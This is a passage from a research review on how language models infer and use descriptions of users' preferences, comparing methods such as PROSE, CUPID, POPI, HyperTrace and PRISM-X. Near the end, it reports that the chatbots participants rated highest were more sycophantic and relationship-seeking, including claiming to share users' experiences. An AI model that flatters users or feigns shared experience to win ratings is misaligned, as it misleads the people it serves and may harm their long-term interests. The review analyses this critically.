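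The second step, verification, is meant to remove such additions. The model splits the description into separate preferences, scores each one against the user's earlier texts, and drops those with too little support. This removed instructions that fitted only one document, such as one to include metric prefixes.

To compare methods, the researchers put the match scores on the 0 to 100 scale, from generic to oracle, that Li and colleagues later used in *PrefDisco*. Averaged over four language models and both tasks, generic responses scored −1.00 and oracle responses 1.83, a range of 2.83. PROSE scored 1.07, so its position on the scale is

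100 × (1.07 − (−1.00)) / 2.83 ≈ 73

| What the model received | Similarity of description (0 to 4) | Match of text (−2 to +2) | 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | – | −1.00 | 0 |
| CIPHER-1 description | 1.44 | 0.14 | 40 |
| One-step description with PROSE's prompts | 1.34 | 0.74 | 61 |
| PROSE description | 1.49 | 1.07 | 73 |
| The user's past examples | – | 1.37 | 84 |
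| PROSE description and past examples | 1.37 | 1.49 | 88 |
| The true preferences (oracle) | 3.87 | 1.83 | 100 |

The paper's main result is PROSE's 33-point lead over CIPHER-1, the version of CIPHER that uses one earlier document. Yet the two methods' descriptions were almost equally accurate (1.49 for PROSE and 1.44 for CIPHER-1). For emails, CIPHER-1's descriptions were more accurate (1.67 against 1.47), but the emails written from them matched the true preferences much less well (0.33 against 1.24). The true list produced the best texts, but small differences in accuracy among the inferred descriptions poorly predicted how well the texts matched the true preferences.

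Length is probably part of the explanation. With GPT-4o, CIPHER-1's descriptions averaged about 65 characters and PROSE's about 490, while the true lists had about 120. A long description can cover more of the true preferences, but its extra instructions make it less similar to the true list. The match score penalises extra instructions only if they interfere with a true preference. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not detect irrelevant preferences well, which is one reason verification added less than 2 points while refinement added about 15. A real user might well notice the effect of an irrelevant preference, such as an unwanted moral about harmony at the end of every summary.

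Results from an early version of PROSE suggest that the same set of preferences can work better or worse depending on their wording and order. When the researchers sorted the inferred preferences by length before the model merged them into one description, performance was 11% lower than when they kept the model's own order. This isn't a pure test of order, because the merged descriptions may also have differed in content.

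Subbiah and colleagues found a larger effect when they supplied PLUME's preferences through steering vectors instead of the prompt. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers add it while the model writes, to push the text towards a trait such as rhyming. With four vectors active at once, most of their methods produced a match score of zero or below. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 1.75 for summaries and 1.95 for emails when Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave it the true preferences in words.

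Past examples alone, without a description, beat every inferred description on average. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring 1.35 with PROSE and 1.32 with examples. That small difference came from the emails, since examples remained ahead for summaries. PROSE did better with preferences about tone, such as being sharply critical, while examples did better with strong formats. When a user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, models tended to infer fragments such as "use 1-2 specific hashtags" and miss the overall format. The two complement each other, and the combination scored highest.

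PROSE's descriptions also used about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the examples, and a user can read a description and correct it.

However, PLUME's artificial users may make examples look unusually good. GPT-4o wrote the examples after being told to "heavily emphasize" the user's four preferences, so each example displays them strongly and consistently. The oracle model gets the same instruction and the same list of preferences, so when GPT-4o is also the model under test, the oracle condition amounts to asking the artificial user to write the text again.

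People write less predictably than simulated users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both GPT-4o and people as the users. Each user revised summaries for an assigned audience, such as young children watching television. The model writing the summaries received either no information about the user, up to five earlier revisions as examples, or a running description of the user's inferred preferences. With simulated users, both the examples and the description beat the baseline after a single revision. With people, the examples brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The description group did improve, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because people in the group mostly cut sentences, and they conclude that neither method helped with human users.

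The study can't settle the matter because only 30 of the 76 people recruited remained in the analysis, split across three groups. The researchers attribute the difference in results to GPT-4o's revisions, which were more extreme and more consistent than people's, making its preferences easier to infer. In one case they report, the model correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but the note gave no lengths, and later summaries did not get shorter.

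In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' human test, 16 participants, three of them machine learning researchers, compared pairs of texts for four of PLUME's preference sets. Texts from PROSE plus examples won 69.4% of comparisons against texts from examples alone and 91.8% against texts from CIPHER. GPT-4o's scores put the methods in the same order, so the test gives those scores some support. But the preferences belonged to the artificial users, and the test did not include the generic or oracle texts, so it cannot show whether a true description gives people what they like.

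### Preferences that change with the context

PLUME's users want the same four things every time, whereas the artificial users in the *CUPID* benchmark (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) want different things in different situations. One of them, a map-maker in Barcelona, wants numbered sections and formal technical language in documents for an environmental agency, but informal bullet points in documents for a technology hub. Both preferences describe him accurately, but each would be wrong for the other client.

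Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 252 such users, each with eight "context factors" (people, places, tools or activities that affect what the user wants) and a preference tied to each factor. Two language models then simulated conversations between user and assistant. The simulated user named the context in the opening request but only hinted at the preference, by complaining about what was wrong with each reply until one fully satisfied the preference.

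Each of the 756 test cases contains eight past conversations and a new request. In a third of the cases, at least one past conversation shares the new request's context and preference, with no deliberate conflict. Another third also includes a conversation from a similar context with the opposite preference. In the remaining third, the user's preference in the same context has reversed over time.

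The model does two separate tasks. First, it states the preference that applies to the new request, and GPT-4o compares this with the true preference, item by item. Second, it answers the request, and GPT-4o scores the answer from 1 to 10 for how well it satisfies the true preference. Kim and colleagues ran the second task with all eight conversations, with only the relevant conversations, and with the true preference itself. The table gives results for six of their ten models. The inference score, which measures the first task, is F1 as a percentage.

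| Model | Inference, all conversations | Answer, all conversations | Answer, relevant conversations only | Answer, true preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 4.76 | 6.12 | 7.36 |
| o3-mini | 39.5 | 6.76 | 8.10 | 9.72 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 6.46 | 7.79 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 5.78 | 8.05 | 9.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 7.68 | 8.95 | 9.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 7.16 | 8.61 | 9.63 |

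These models are from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models infer preferences. The differences between the columns are more useful because they show where a model went wrong. GPT-4o gained 2.74 points in total when given the true preference. Removing the irrelevant conversations alone produced about half of that gain, so much of the model's difficulty was in identifying which past conversations applied. Kim and colleagues read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences and found that 86% described a preference from the wrong context.

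Unexpectedly, the models did best on users who had changed their minds. Kim and colleagues traced this to the models' tendency to rely on the most recent conversations, which tended to be the relevant ones for these users. A good score on these users therefore does not show that a model detected the change.

Across the ten models, inference and answer scores were correlated at 0.764. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that personalisation depends on inferring preferences, and they recommend running only the inference task to save money. But the model does not use its stated inference when it answers, and a more capable model is likely to do better at both tasks. The table also contains large exceptions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred preferences better than o3-mini, but its answers satisfied them less well.

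Another of their experiments is more direct because it changed the input while keeping the model the same. Giving Mistral 7B summaries of the past conversations instead of the full text raised its inference score from 28.6 to 41.8, but its answer score only from 4.76 to 5.02. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same change raised the inference score by just 2.5 points and the answer score from 5.78 to 6.81. The inference scores alone would have been a misleading measure of how much the summaries improved either model's answers.

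### What an oracle score proves

In their oracle tests, PLUME and CUPID both give the model the user's true preference and score its output against that same preference. The oracle scores are mostly high, so the lower scores in the normal test come mainly from the model failing to find the preference. *APM* (2026) tests for the same problem with a narrower "routing oracle", which gives the model only the user's strongest style principle.

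An oracle's score depends little on whether the preferences are sensible. PRELUDE and PLUME use the same kinds of document but assign different preferences. For encyclopaedia articles, PRELUDE's reader wants short bullet points, as many real readers might, while PLUME's wants a rhyming screenplay full of slang, which few people would. Yet the oracle's average match score was higher with PLUME's preferences, at 1.71 compared with 1.62 for summaries and 1.95 compared with 1.57 for emails. This is possible because the score measures only agreement with the listed preferences.

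The same would be true of a list that described a real person badly. If Maya's record were the list, the two-sentence reply about her sleeping bag would set the 100 point on PLUME's scale and the full washing instructions would set the 0 point, so any method that moved a model closer to the two-sentence reply would count as progress.

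## Descriptions trained to improve the response

PLUME and CUPID could check an inferred description against the true one. With a real user, there is often only a record of which responses the user chose, and many descriptions can explain the same choice. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The user may like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity.

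A description p explains the choice of response a over response b if S(a, p) > S(b, p). All three descriptions of the pizza lover pass this test, but further choices can rule some of them out. If the user later picks a long, sober lentil recipe over "Steak!", a preference for vegetarian food becomes the most likely explanation. But if the vegetarian answers this user sees are always the shorter ones, no number of choices can distinguish a preference for vegetarian food from a preference for short answers. The difference matters when the user asks for a dinner recipe, because one description calls for a dish without meat and the other for a short answer.

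### Explaining both sides of a choice

Balepur and colleagues took datasets in which each request has a chosen response and a rejected one, and asked a language model for a one-sentence persona of a user who would prefer the chosen response. They then swapped the responses to get a persona of a user who would prefer the rejected one. In one example, the request is about taking brownies to a cake sale. Someone who values simplicity may prefer the chosen response because it is direct, while a practical person may prefer the rejected one because it also covers packaging.

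The researchers had no true persona to compare against, so they showed GPT-4o each persona with both responses and asked which response that user would prefer. Given personas from Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o chose the intended response 91% of the time, and its judgements agreed with those of three doctoral students 90% of the time. The paper calls the 91% figure accuracy, but all three pizza personas pass the same test. The test shows that a persona would explain the choice, but not whether it was anyone's actual reason.

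The doctoral students also rated 80 personas. They found the personas for both chosen and rejected responses plausible, but thought that those for rejected responses described fewer people. A rejected response may therefore suit a less common taste.

Balepur and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama 8B, to write a response from a request and a persona. They trained it only on the chosen responses and their personas, because adding the rejected ones helped little. Someone who would prefer a rejected response to the chosen one might still want something better than either.

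For comparison, they trained a second model on the same choices without personas, and gave both models personas at test time. An LLM judge compared the responses on personalisation and on general quality. The researchers averaged the two results on a scale where 0 is an even split and 100 means winning every comparison that was not a tie. The model trained with personas scored 13.4 with the personas behind chosen responses and 23.7 with those behind rejected ones. The second score was apparently higher because those personas have less common tastes, and ordinary training had already taught the second model to suit common ones. The judge is a weak measure of personalisation, though, since it agreed with two of the researchers only 62% of the time.

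Fitting the persona could also reduce response quality. On one dialogue dataset, the researchers gave the trained model a persona borrowed from a similar request and compared its responses with those of the ordinary model without a persona. On personalisation, the tailored responses won 55.8% of comparisons and lost 19.2%, but on quality they won 25.4% and lost 49.4%. The rest were ties.

Eight students wrote 144 personas and rated responses to them. On a set of advice queries, they rated the model trained with personas as significantly better at adapting and roughly as good at answering the question. On the dialogue dataset, the improvement was minor. Each student wrote three personas for every question, so some were probably imagined. The students' ratings of how well a response adapted to the persona measure compliance, as judged by the persona's author.

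### Training the summary writer

A developer can also train a model to write whichever explanation works best, instead of looking for the true one. *RLPF* (2024) rewards a summary of someone's past activity if another model can use it to predict what the person does next. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) rewards a summary if it helps a reward model predict which responses the user prefers. The paper argues against defining a ground truth for good summaries and proposes judging a summary by those predictions. Its reward models were 11% to 77% more accurate than one that assumes everybody has the same tastes. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* observes that models trained this way to write profiles all depend on some labelled task to define a good profile.

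Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, apply the idea to the response itself. Their system has two models, a summary writer and a generator, which all users share. Training works as follows:

1. The summary writer reads signals about a user, such as four pairs of responses with the user's choices marked, and writes several candidate summaries.
2. The generator takes another request for which the user's choice is known. It calculates how probable the chosen and rejected responses are when it reads a summary, and how probable they are without one.
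3. A summary earns a higher reward the more it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, adjusts the summary writer so that it produces more summaries like the successful ones.

The generator stays fixed during these steps. Developers can then fine-tune the generator to use the summaries better, or give the summaries to a different model.

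For a summary z, a request x, a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ( β·log[π(y₁ | x, z) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β·log[π(y₂ | x, z) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

Here π(y | x, z) is the probability the generator gives to a response when given the summary, and π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability without it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. If β is 1 and a summary doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in the outer brackets is log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. A summary that changes neither probability has a loss of 0.69. A further penalty limits how far training changes the summary writer's output.

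This formula does not compare z with a true description of the user. If "is vegetarian" and "likes short answers" both double the probability of "Pizza!" and halve that of the steak response, they earn the same reward. Chen and colleagues show mathematically that the loss favours summaries that add information about the user's choices beyond what the request supplies. A code word could carry this information as well as a sentence, so they checked the summaries for gibberish. On one dataset, 99.8% of the tokens in the trained summaries came from the 50,000 most frequent English words.

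### Results with trained summaries

Chen and colleagues tested POPI mainly on three datasets of artificial users. In ELIX, the users want scientific explanations at one of five levels, from primary-school child to expert. In Review, they want reviews with a particular slant or length, covering films, shows and other media. In Roleplay, each user is a detailed fictional person. Neither model is given the user's persona, but GPT-4o uses it to judge whether the personalised response fits the persona better than the generic one. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement on a generic response.

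The summary writer and the original generator were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters. The researchers also gave the finished summaries to eight other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini, without further training.

| Dataset and response writer | Raw signals | Untrained summary | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX, original generator | 49.3% | 47.4% | 63.8% |
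| ELIX, average of eight other models | 63.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% |
| Review, original generator | 53.5% | 57.7% | 81.0% |
| Review, average of eight other models | 62.9% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| Roleplay, original generator | 35.3% | 39.4% | 55.4% |
| Roleplay, average of eight other models | 43.0% | 47.6% | 52.6% |

The trained summaries were also much shorter. On ELIX they averaged 53 tokens, compared with 536 for untrained summaries and 3,175 for the raw signals. Brevity does not explain the gain, because untrained summaries of about 79 tokens still won only 47.5% of the time.

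Some results differ from the averages. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 did better with the raw signals (79.4%) than with the trained summaries (70.9%), and Claude 4 Sonnet also did slightly better with the raw signals. A strong model may be able to infer the preference from them directly. On Roleplay, Claude 4 Sonnet's responses using the trained summaries won only 37.6% of comparisons with its generic responses, which therefore usually fitted the personas better.

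A fourth dataset, AlignX, consists of forum discussions and has no personas for a judge to read, so the researchers measured how often a summary shifted the original generator's probabilities towards the response the user preferred. Trained summaries did so 54.6% of the time on the test set with mixed signals, compared with 52.1% for untrained ones. When the only signals were past choices or the user's own posts, the result was indistinguishable from chance. After the researchers also fine-tuned the generator, raw signals beat trained summaries on all four of the dataset's test sets.

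POPI writes one summary per user and assumes that preferences are stable. Writing a new summary for every request raised the ELIX win rate only from 63.8% to 66.4%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for the assumption, but an ELIX user's level of education doesn't change from one question to the next, so the result is weak evidence about someone like Maya, who wants brevity until she needs instructions.

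### What the summaries describe

Some trained summaries describe the user well. For an ELIX user whose hidden persona is a child, the summary lists a preference for "child-centric language and simple definitions". For an expert, it lists technical accuracy and jargon. The untrained summaries for these users are long, generic and sometimes wrong. The one for the child, for example, lists a preference for formal language.

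In a Roleplay example, by contrast, the hidden persona is a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability and likes detailed information. The trained summary begins, "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics". It describes a chatbot and contains nothing about the engineer. Chen and colleagues explain that when the signals hold little useful information, the penalty for straying pulls the summary back towards the model's usual way of talking. They judge such summaries uninformative but harmless. Being harmless may be enough to outperform the untrained summaries on Roleplay, since those made responses worse than generic ones.

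Another experiment produced summaries that worked well only with the generator trained alongside the summary writer. Using smaller models, the researchers alternated between training the summary writer and training the generator, so that each could adapt to the other. The summaries grew from 223 tokens to 2,048. With the adapted generator, they won 54.6% of comparisons, not far below the 58.1% from the usual procedure. With the original generator, they won 17.0%, compared with 52.5% for summaries from the usual procedure. An accurate description in ordinary English should help any competent generator, so much of these summaries' usefulness must have come from something other than a plain description of the user.

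### Scoring the profile and the response separately

POPI's experiments score responses but not the accuracy of the summaries, while *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scores both. It also directly addresses the pizza problem by keeping five competing hypotheses about the user, each with a weight. After every choice, a language model estimates how probable that choice would be under each hypothesis, and the system multiplies that hypothesis's weight by this probability.

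Suppose the hypotheses that the user prefers vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity start with equal weights, and the user then picks the long lentil recipe over "Steak!". If that choice has probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 under the three hypotheses, their new weights are 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14. The system now favours the vegetarian hypothesis but can still return to the others.

Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 PRISM participants and 50 simulated users from a benchmark called PersonaMem-v2. They took three measurements:

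- **Profile alignment** is an LLM judge's score, from 0 to 5, for how well the final profile agrees with the participant's survey answers or the simulated user's persona.
- **Preference prediction** is how often the system correctly predicts which of the available responses the user chose.
- **Response alignment** is the new response's similarity to the one the user chose, minus its similarity to the closest rejected one. A positive score means that the new response is nearer to the user's choice.

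The table compares HyperTrace with the two other methods that produced both a profile and new responses. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a running list of up to ten points about the user, and HyperAlign extracts five hypotheses from the whole history. The last two columns are averages after 20 turns of conversation.

| Users | Method | Profile alignment | Preference prediction | Response alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
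| PRISM | Dynamic Cheatsheet | 3.91 | 54% | −0.14 |
| PRISM | HyperAlign | 3.94 | 50% | −0.01 |
| PRISM | HyperTrace | 4.19 | 61% | 0.07 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Dynamic Cheatsheet | 4.25 | 30% | −0.47 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | HyperAlign | 4.38 | 29% | −0.52 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | HyperTrace | 4.36 | 38% | −0.44 |

On PRISM, the method with the most accurate profiles also gave the best responses. But on PersonaMem-v2, HyperAlign had the most accurate profiles and came last on both other measures. Its lead over HyperTrace in profile alignment is tiny, but its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet is wider, and Dynamic Cheatsheet still gave better responses.

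Removing one component of HyperTrace at a time gave similarly mixed results on PRISM. Without the step that merges each conversation's hypotheses into long-term memory, the system had the least accurate profiles of the five versions (4.09) but the highest response alignment (0.11). Without the filter that skips uninformative turns such as greetings, it had the most accurate profiles (4.25) but the worst predictions (51%). With 50 users and differences this small, chance could explain the order. PROSE and CIPHER-1 showed a similar mismatch on PLUME's artificial users, with nearly equal accuracy but very different writing.

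PRISM's survey answers are only weakly related to the participants' later ratings, so a profile can match the survey and still not reflect what the person chose. The participants never saw HyperTrace's responses. Response alignment also shares a weakness with LaMP's word overlap, because an answer the participants would have liked more could score badly for differing from the one they chose.

### Would users recognise themselves?

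If only the response matters, an untrue description that produces a good response, such as the mistaken one that gets Maya her full washing instructions, is no worse than a true one. But a developer who cares only about the response does not need a description, and can fine-tune a model on the person's ratings instead. Nam et al. and Chen et al. both present readable text as an advantage because users can inspect and edit it. That advantage depends on users being able to tell whether the text is true. A user who corrected a mistaken but effective summary might get worse responses.

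Chen and colleagues' main tests used artificial users, who cannot be asked about their summaries, and Shen and colleagues compared profiles with records without asking the participants. *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (2024) trained a model to write profiles that improve recommendations, then had people and GPT-4 compare how interpretable the profiles were before and after training. It reports that training did not make them less interpretable. However, an interpretable profile can still be wrong about its subject.

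Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, with 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer. Three language models wrote 12 profiles of each person from their listening history. The participants rated how well each profile matched their taste, without knowing that the set also included five profiles of somebody else. They rated their own profiles higher than these decoys. The researchers then measured how well a recommendation system could use each profile to pick out ten tracks the person had played from among 1,000 they had not.

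The profiles that people recognised were only slightly more useful to the system. Higher ratings were weakly associated with better recommendations for two of the language models, but not for DeepSeek-R1's profiles. Ratings were about the same whether a profile covered one month of listening or a year, but recommendations mostly improved with the longer period, partly because the test tracks came from the whole year.

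One participant was sad to find no mention in their profile of carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but seldom streamed because they did not know how to find good tracks. Training a profile to predict listening would reward leaving those genres out, even though this listener wanted help with them.

These profiles were untrained and were used to recommend songs to one company's staff, so the gap may be a different size for chatbot responses. Training could well widen the gap, since the reward depends only on usefulness. Sguerra and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in a system if they do not recognise themselves in its profile of them, and suggest writing one profile for the user to read and another for the system to use. But correcting the first profile would then not change the recommendations unless the developers also applied the correction to the second.

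## How people rate responses built on accurate information about users

The Deezer employees rated written profiles of themselves, but the system that used those profiles only chose songs. *PRISM-X* is a similar experiment with chatbot responses. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had information about that participant and two did not.

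### How the four models differed

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

The prompted model was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in the size of the model (8 billion or 70 billion parameters) and in the kind of description. One kind gave only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment. The other added a profile written by GPT-4o and the participant's 2023 statement about how an AI model should behave. GPT-4o based the profile on the participant's details, statement and old conversations, including which responses the participant had chosen and rejected.

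The third model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama, further trained on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants from the first study. This tuned it to the group's preferences, but it had no information about the individual user, so its responses were still generic.

The fourth model had the same training data, but it also learned something about each participant separately. In place of a written description, it reads ten artificial tokens, which are vectors of numbers that training adjusts and nobody can read. Training produced ten sets of these tokens, V₁ to V₁₀, which all participants share, and a separate list of weights for each person. The tokens for participant i are

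eᵢ = wᵢ₁·V₁ + wᵢ₂·V₂ + … + wᵢ₁₀·V₁₀

The structure resembles that of PersonalLLM's artificial users, except that the weights come from a real person's ratings. The training loss has the same form as POPI's, with the person's tokens in place of the written summary. The researchers gave half the training weight to each person's own tokens and half to a shared set, so the model also learned what most people liked.

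Every participant had four conversations with each model, one on each of PRISM's three kinds of topic (anything, values and controversy) and one about their emotional wellbeing. The participant wrote one opening message, saw each model's reply, and chose the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

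### People liked the prompted model least

The last four columns compare each model with the generic one.

| Model | Share of first-reply choices | Odds ratio, first-reply choice | Odds ratio, ranked first after the conversation | Difference in rating | Difference in weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted with a description | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |
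| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Tuned on individual ratings | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |

An odds ratio of 0.80 here means participants chose the prompted model about 0.80 times as often as the generic one (17.7% compared with 22.0%). Kirk and colleagues estimate from the full rankings that a participant would place the prompted model above the generic one 43% of the time.

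Participants also chose the prompted model's first reply as the most personalised less often than the generic model's, although the generic model had no information about them. However, in 79% of trials, a person's favourite reply was also the one they called most personalised. People may therefore have used "personalised" to mean "good", so their choices are weak evidence about whether they noticed the tailoring.

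Both tuned models did well. Individual tuning scored only 1.46 points higher than pooled tuning, and the rankings showed no clear difference, with an estimated win rate of 51%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what PRISM's participants liked in general. Kirk and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the pooled model's success. If people returned to the topics they had discussed two years earlier, a model could partly adapt to the person by adapting to the topic. Even so, the experiment gives little support to the idea that a response must contain information about a person to please them.

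The participants' judgements were also somewhat noisy, since the model they ranked first was the one they had rated highest in only 69% of trials. They sent the prompted and generic models about the same number of messages, so their behaviour showed no penalty for the prompted one.

### Were the descriptions accurate?

The information in the prompts was two years old. The share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, and their preferences might have changed too.

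After the conversations, Kirk and colleagues showed participants their statements from 2023 and asked whether these still represented their preferences. Of the 530 people, 92% agreed or strongly agreed. Almost half edited the text, but the changes were small, averaging 57 characters across all participants. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, so the 92% could be slightly too high. But participants preferred the tuned models, which learned from equally old ratings, so the age of the information explains little of the prompted model's poor result.

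The 92% figure applies only to the participants' own statements. Half of the participants talked to a prompted model that had their demographic details but not their statements. The other half talked to one that also had a profile written by GPT-4o, which the participants did not review.

The information the paper prints for one participant, a retired man aged 55 to 64, gives some reason for doubt. The text labelled as his preference description is about teamwork. It includes the sentence "People are stronger when in unity" but contains nothing about how an AI model should answer him. The GPT-4o profile describes a man who values "collaborative principles" and wants factual, neutral, well-structured replies without negative language. The instructions to GPT-4o included a sample profile of a "mature male" with nearly the same traits. The researchers may have based the sample on this man. But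 GPT-4o read the sample before writing every participant's profile, so it could have copied parts of it into the profiles of quite different people.

A statement can also be accurate but do little to help a model tailor its responses. When Kirk and colleagues grouped the preferences in the participants' statements, many of the groups were about honesty, factual accuracy, politeness, clarity and lack of bias. Developers already train models to have these qualities, and even a sincere request for them hardly distinguishes one user from another. PLUME's artificial users had deliberately unusual preferences, which helps explain why a true description was so useful there and apparently so much less useful here.

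### Shorter replies

All four models had an instruction to keep replies to about 50 words. The prompted model's first replies averaged 262 characters (about 44 words), compared with 306 (51 words) for the generic model and 355 (59 words) for the tuned models. The word counts are estimates based on roughly six characters per word, including spaces. The models people liked best were the ones that tended to exceed the limit.

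Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in a first reply went with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. A reply 44 characters shorter than the generic one would then have an odds ratio of

1.57^(−0.44) ≈ 0.82

which is almost the same as the 0.80 they observed. They also repeated the main analyses with length included.

| Model, compared with generic | First-reply choice | Adjusted for length | Ranked first | Adjusted for length | Rating | Adjusted for length |
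|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −3.61 | −1.96 |
| Pooled tuning | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.19 | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Individual tuning | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.70 | 1.19 | +5.78 | +3.26 |

Adjusting for reply length removed the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings, but only about half of its disadvantage in ratings. Pooled tuning lost its advantage in first-reply choices, while individual tuning kept a small one. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the prompted model did worse largely because its replies were shorter.

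The adjusted figures estimate how the prompted model would compare with a generic model that wrote replies of the same length. They do not show that the description was harmless, because the description, or the accompanying instruction to tailor replies, may have caused the model to write less. If so, the shorter replies are part of the effect of personalisation, and adjusting for length removes some of what the experiment was meant to measure.

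The retired man's profile shows how this could happen. GPT-4o inferred from conversations in the first study that he favours concise responses and tends to reject "overly verbose" ones. The researchers had already told the models in that study to stay under 50 words, so a reply he rejected as verbose might have been only 80 words long. The new model is given his dislike of long answers and a 50-word limit, but not the length of the replies he rejected. An accurate observation about one set of replies can thus become bad advice for the next, much as Maya's preference for short answers does when she asks about her sleeping bag.

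Shortening also occurs in models other than small Llama models. Hong and colleagues compared several assistants with and without a user profile and found that all except GPT-5.5 systematically wrote less when they had the profile. The more an assistant shortened its responses, the less the evaluator preferred them, with a correlation of 0.96. Because the assistants differ in many other ways, this cannot prove that length was the cause. But it fits the pattern in PRISM-X, and Hong and colleagues reasonably conclude that a model should adapt the content of a response rather than apply a generic change of style.

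### Model size and the kind of description

Kirk and colleagues warn that they used small open-weight models with unoptimised prompts, and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models. The warning is fair, since even the larger Llama is far behind the leading models of 2026.

But within the experiment, the larger model did worse. The appendix separates the four groups of participants who talked to a prompted model, and gives these estimated ratings for conversations without technical errors:

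| Description in the prompt | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, statement and GPT-4o profile | 58.4 | 52.3 |
| Demographics only | 57.4 | 51.4 |

Participants rated the prompted models 3.61 points below the generic model overall, but they rated the larger prompted model 6 points below the smaller one. If the groups were equal in size, the smaller prompted model scored only about 0.6 points below the generic model, and the larger one about 6.6 points below. The smaller prompted model is the fair comparison because the generic model had 8 billion parameters, and a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance.

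Most of the penalty therefore came from the larger model, and the experiment had no generic version of that model. The description may have made its replies worse, or participants might have disliked its 50-word replies anyway. The results cannot separate these explanations, so they do not establish Kirk and colleagues' claim that personal information "actively hurt" the responses. They support only the conclusion that adding information about the user to the same model brought no visible benefit.

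The comparison between the two kinds of description is cleaner. The longer prompts averaged 581 tokens, compared with 175 for demographics alone, and included what participants had said they wanted and evidence of what they had chosen. The difference in ratings was 0.9 points and was not statistically significant. Differences in first-reply choices and rankings were also within the range of chance. The results are consistent with the longer description raising ratings by almost 4 points or lowering them by about 2.

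A footnote in the paper gives average ratings of 52 for demographics and 59 for summaries, which would be a large advantage for the richer description. But those numbers are close to the estimates for the larger model with demographics and the smaller model with summaries, so the gap seems to combine the effects of description and model size.

Distaste for the method did not cause the lack of benefit. Participants rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalising an AI model, giving an average of 76 out of 100 to learning from instructions they had written, 73 to learning from their ratings and 61 to using demographic details.

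### What participants rewarded in the tuned models

GPT-5.4 scored the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. The tuned models, which people preferred, scored 0.46 points higher than the other two on specificity, meaning concrete content that suits the person's situation. But they also scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy, which is excessive agreement and flattery, and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which includes claiming to share the user's experiences. Their side of a conversation was 297 characters longer on average.

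Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking. With the other traits and length held constant, one extra point of specificity went with 4.88 more rating points, one of sycophancy with 2.25, and one of relationship-seeking with 1.11. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait gives a rough estimate of how much it contributed to the tuned models' average lead of about 6.9 points over the other two models. Specificity would account for about 2.2 points of that lead, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. Length would account for about 1.9. These are correlations, so some of the effects may be due to qualities that nobody scored.

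A model can earn a higher rating by being more useful to a particular person or by agreeing with them more. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to repair conflicts or help others, and they warn that short-term ratings may reward behaviour that serves people badly over time. Participants in PRISM-X rated each conversation within minutes, so their ratings are direct evidence of what they liked but weak evidence of whether they would be glad of the advice a month later.

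### Attributes from real conversations

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used newer models and divided personalisation into three stages: working out lasting facts about the user, deciding which of them matter for a request, and writing the response. Three paid annotators judged the results at every stage. The researchers supplied approved information to the last stage so that they could test the writing separately from earlier mistakes.

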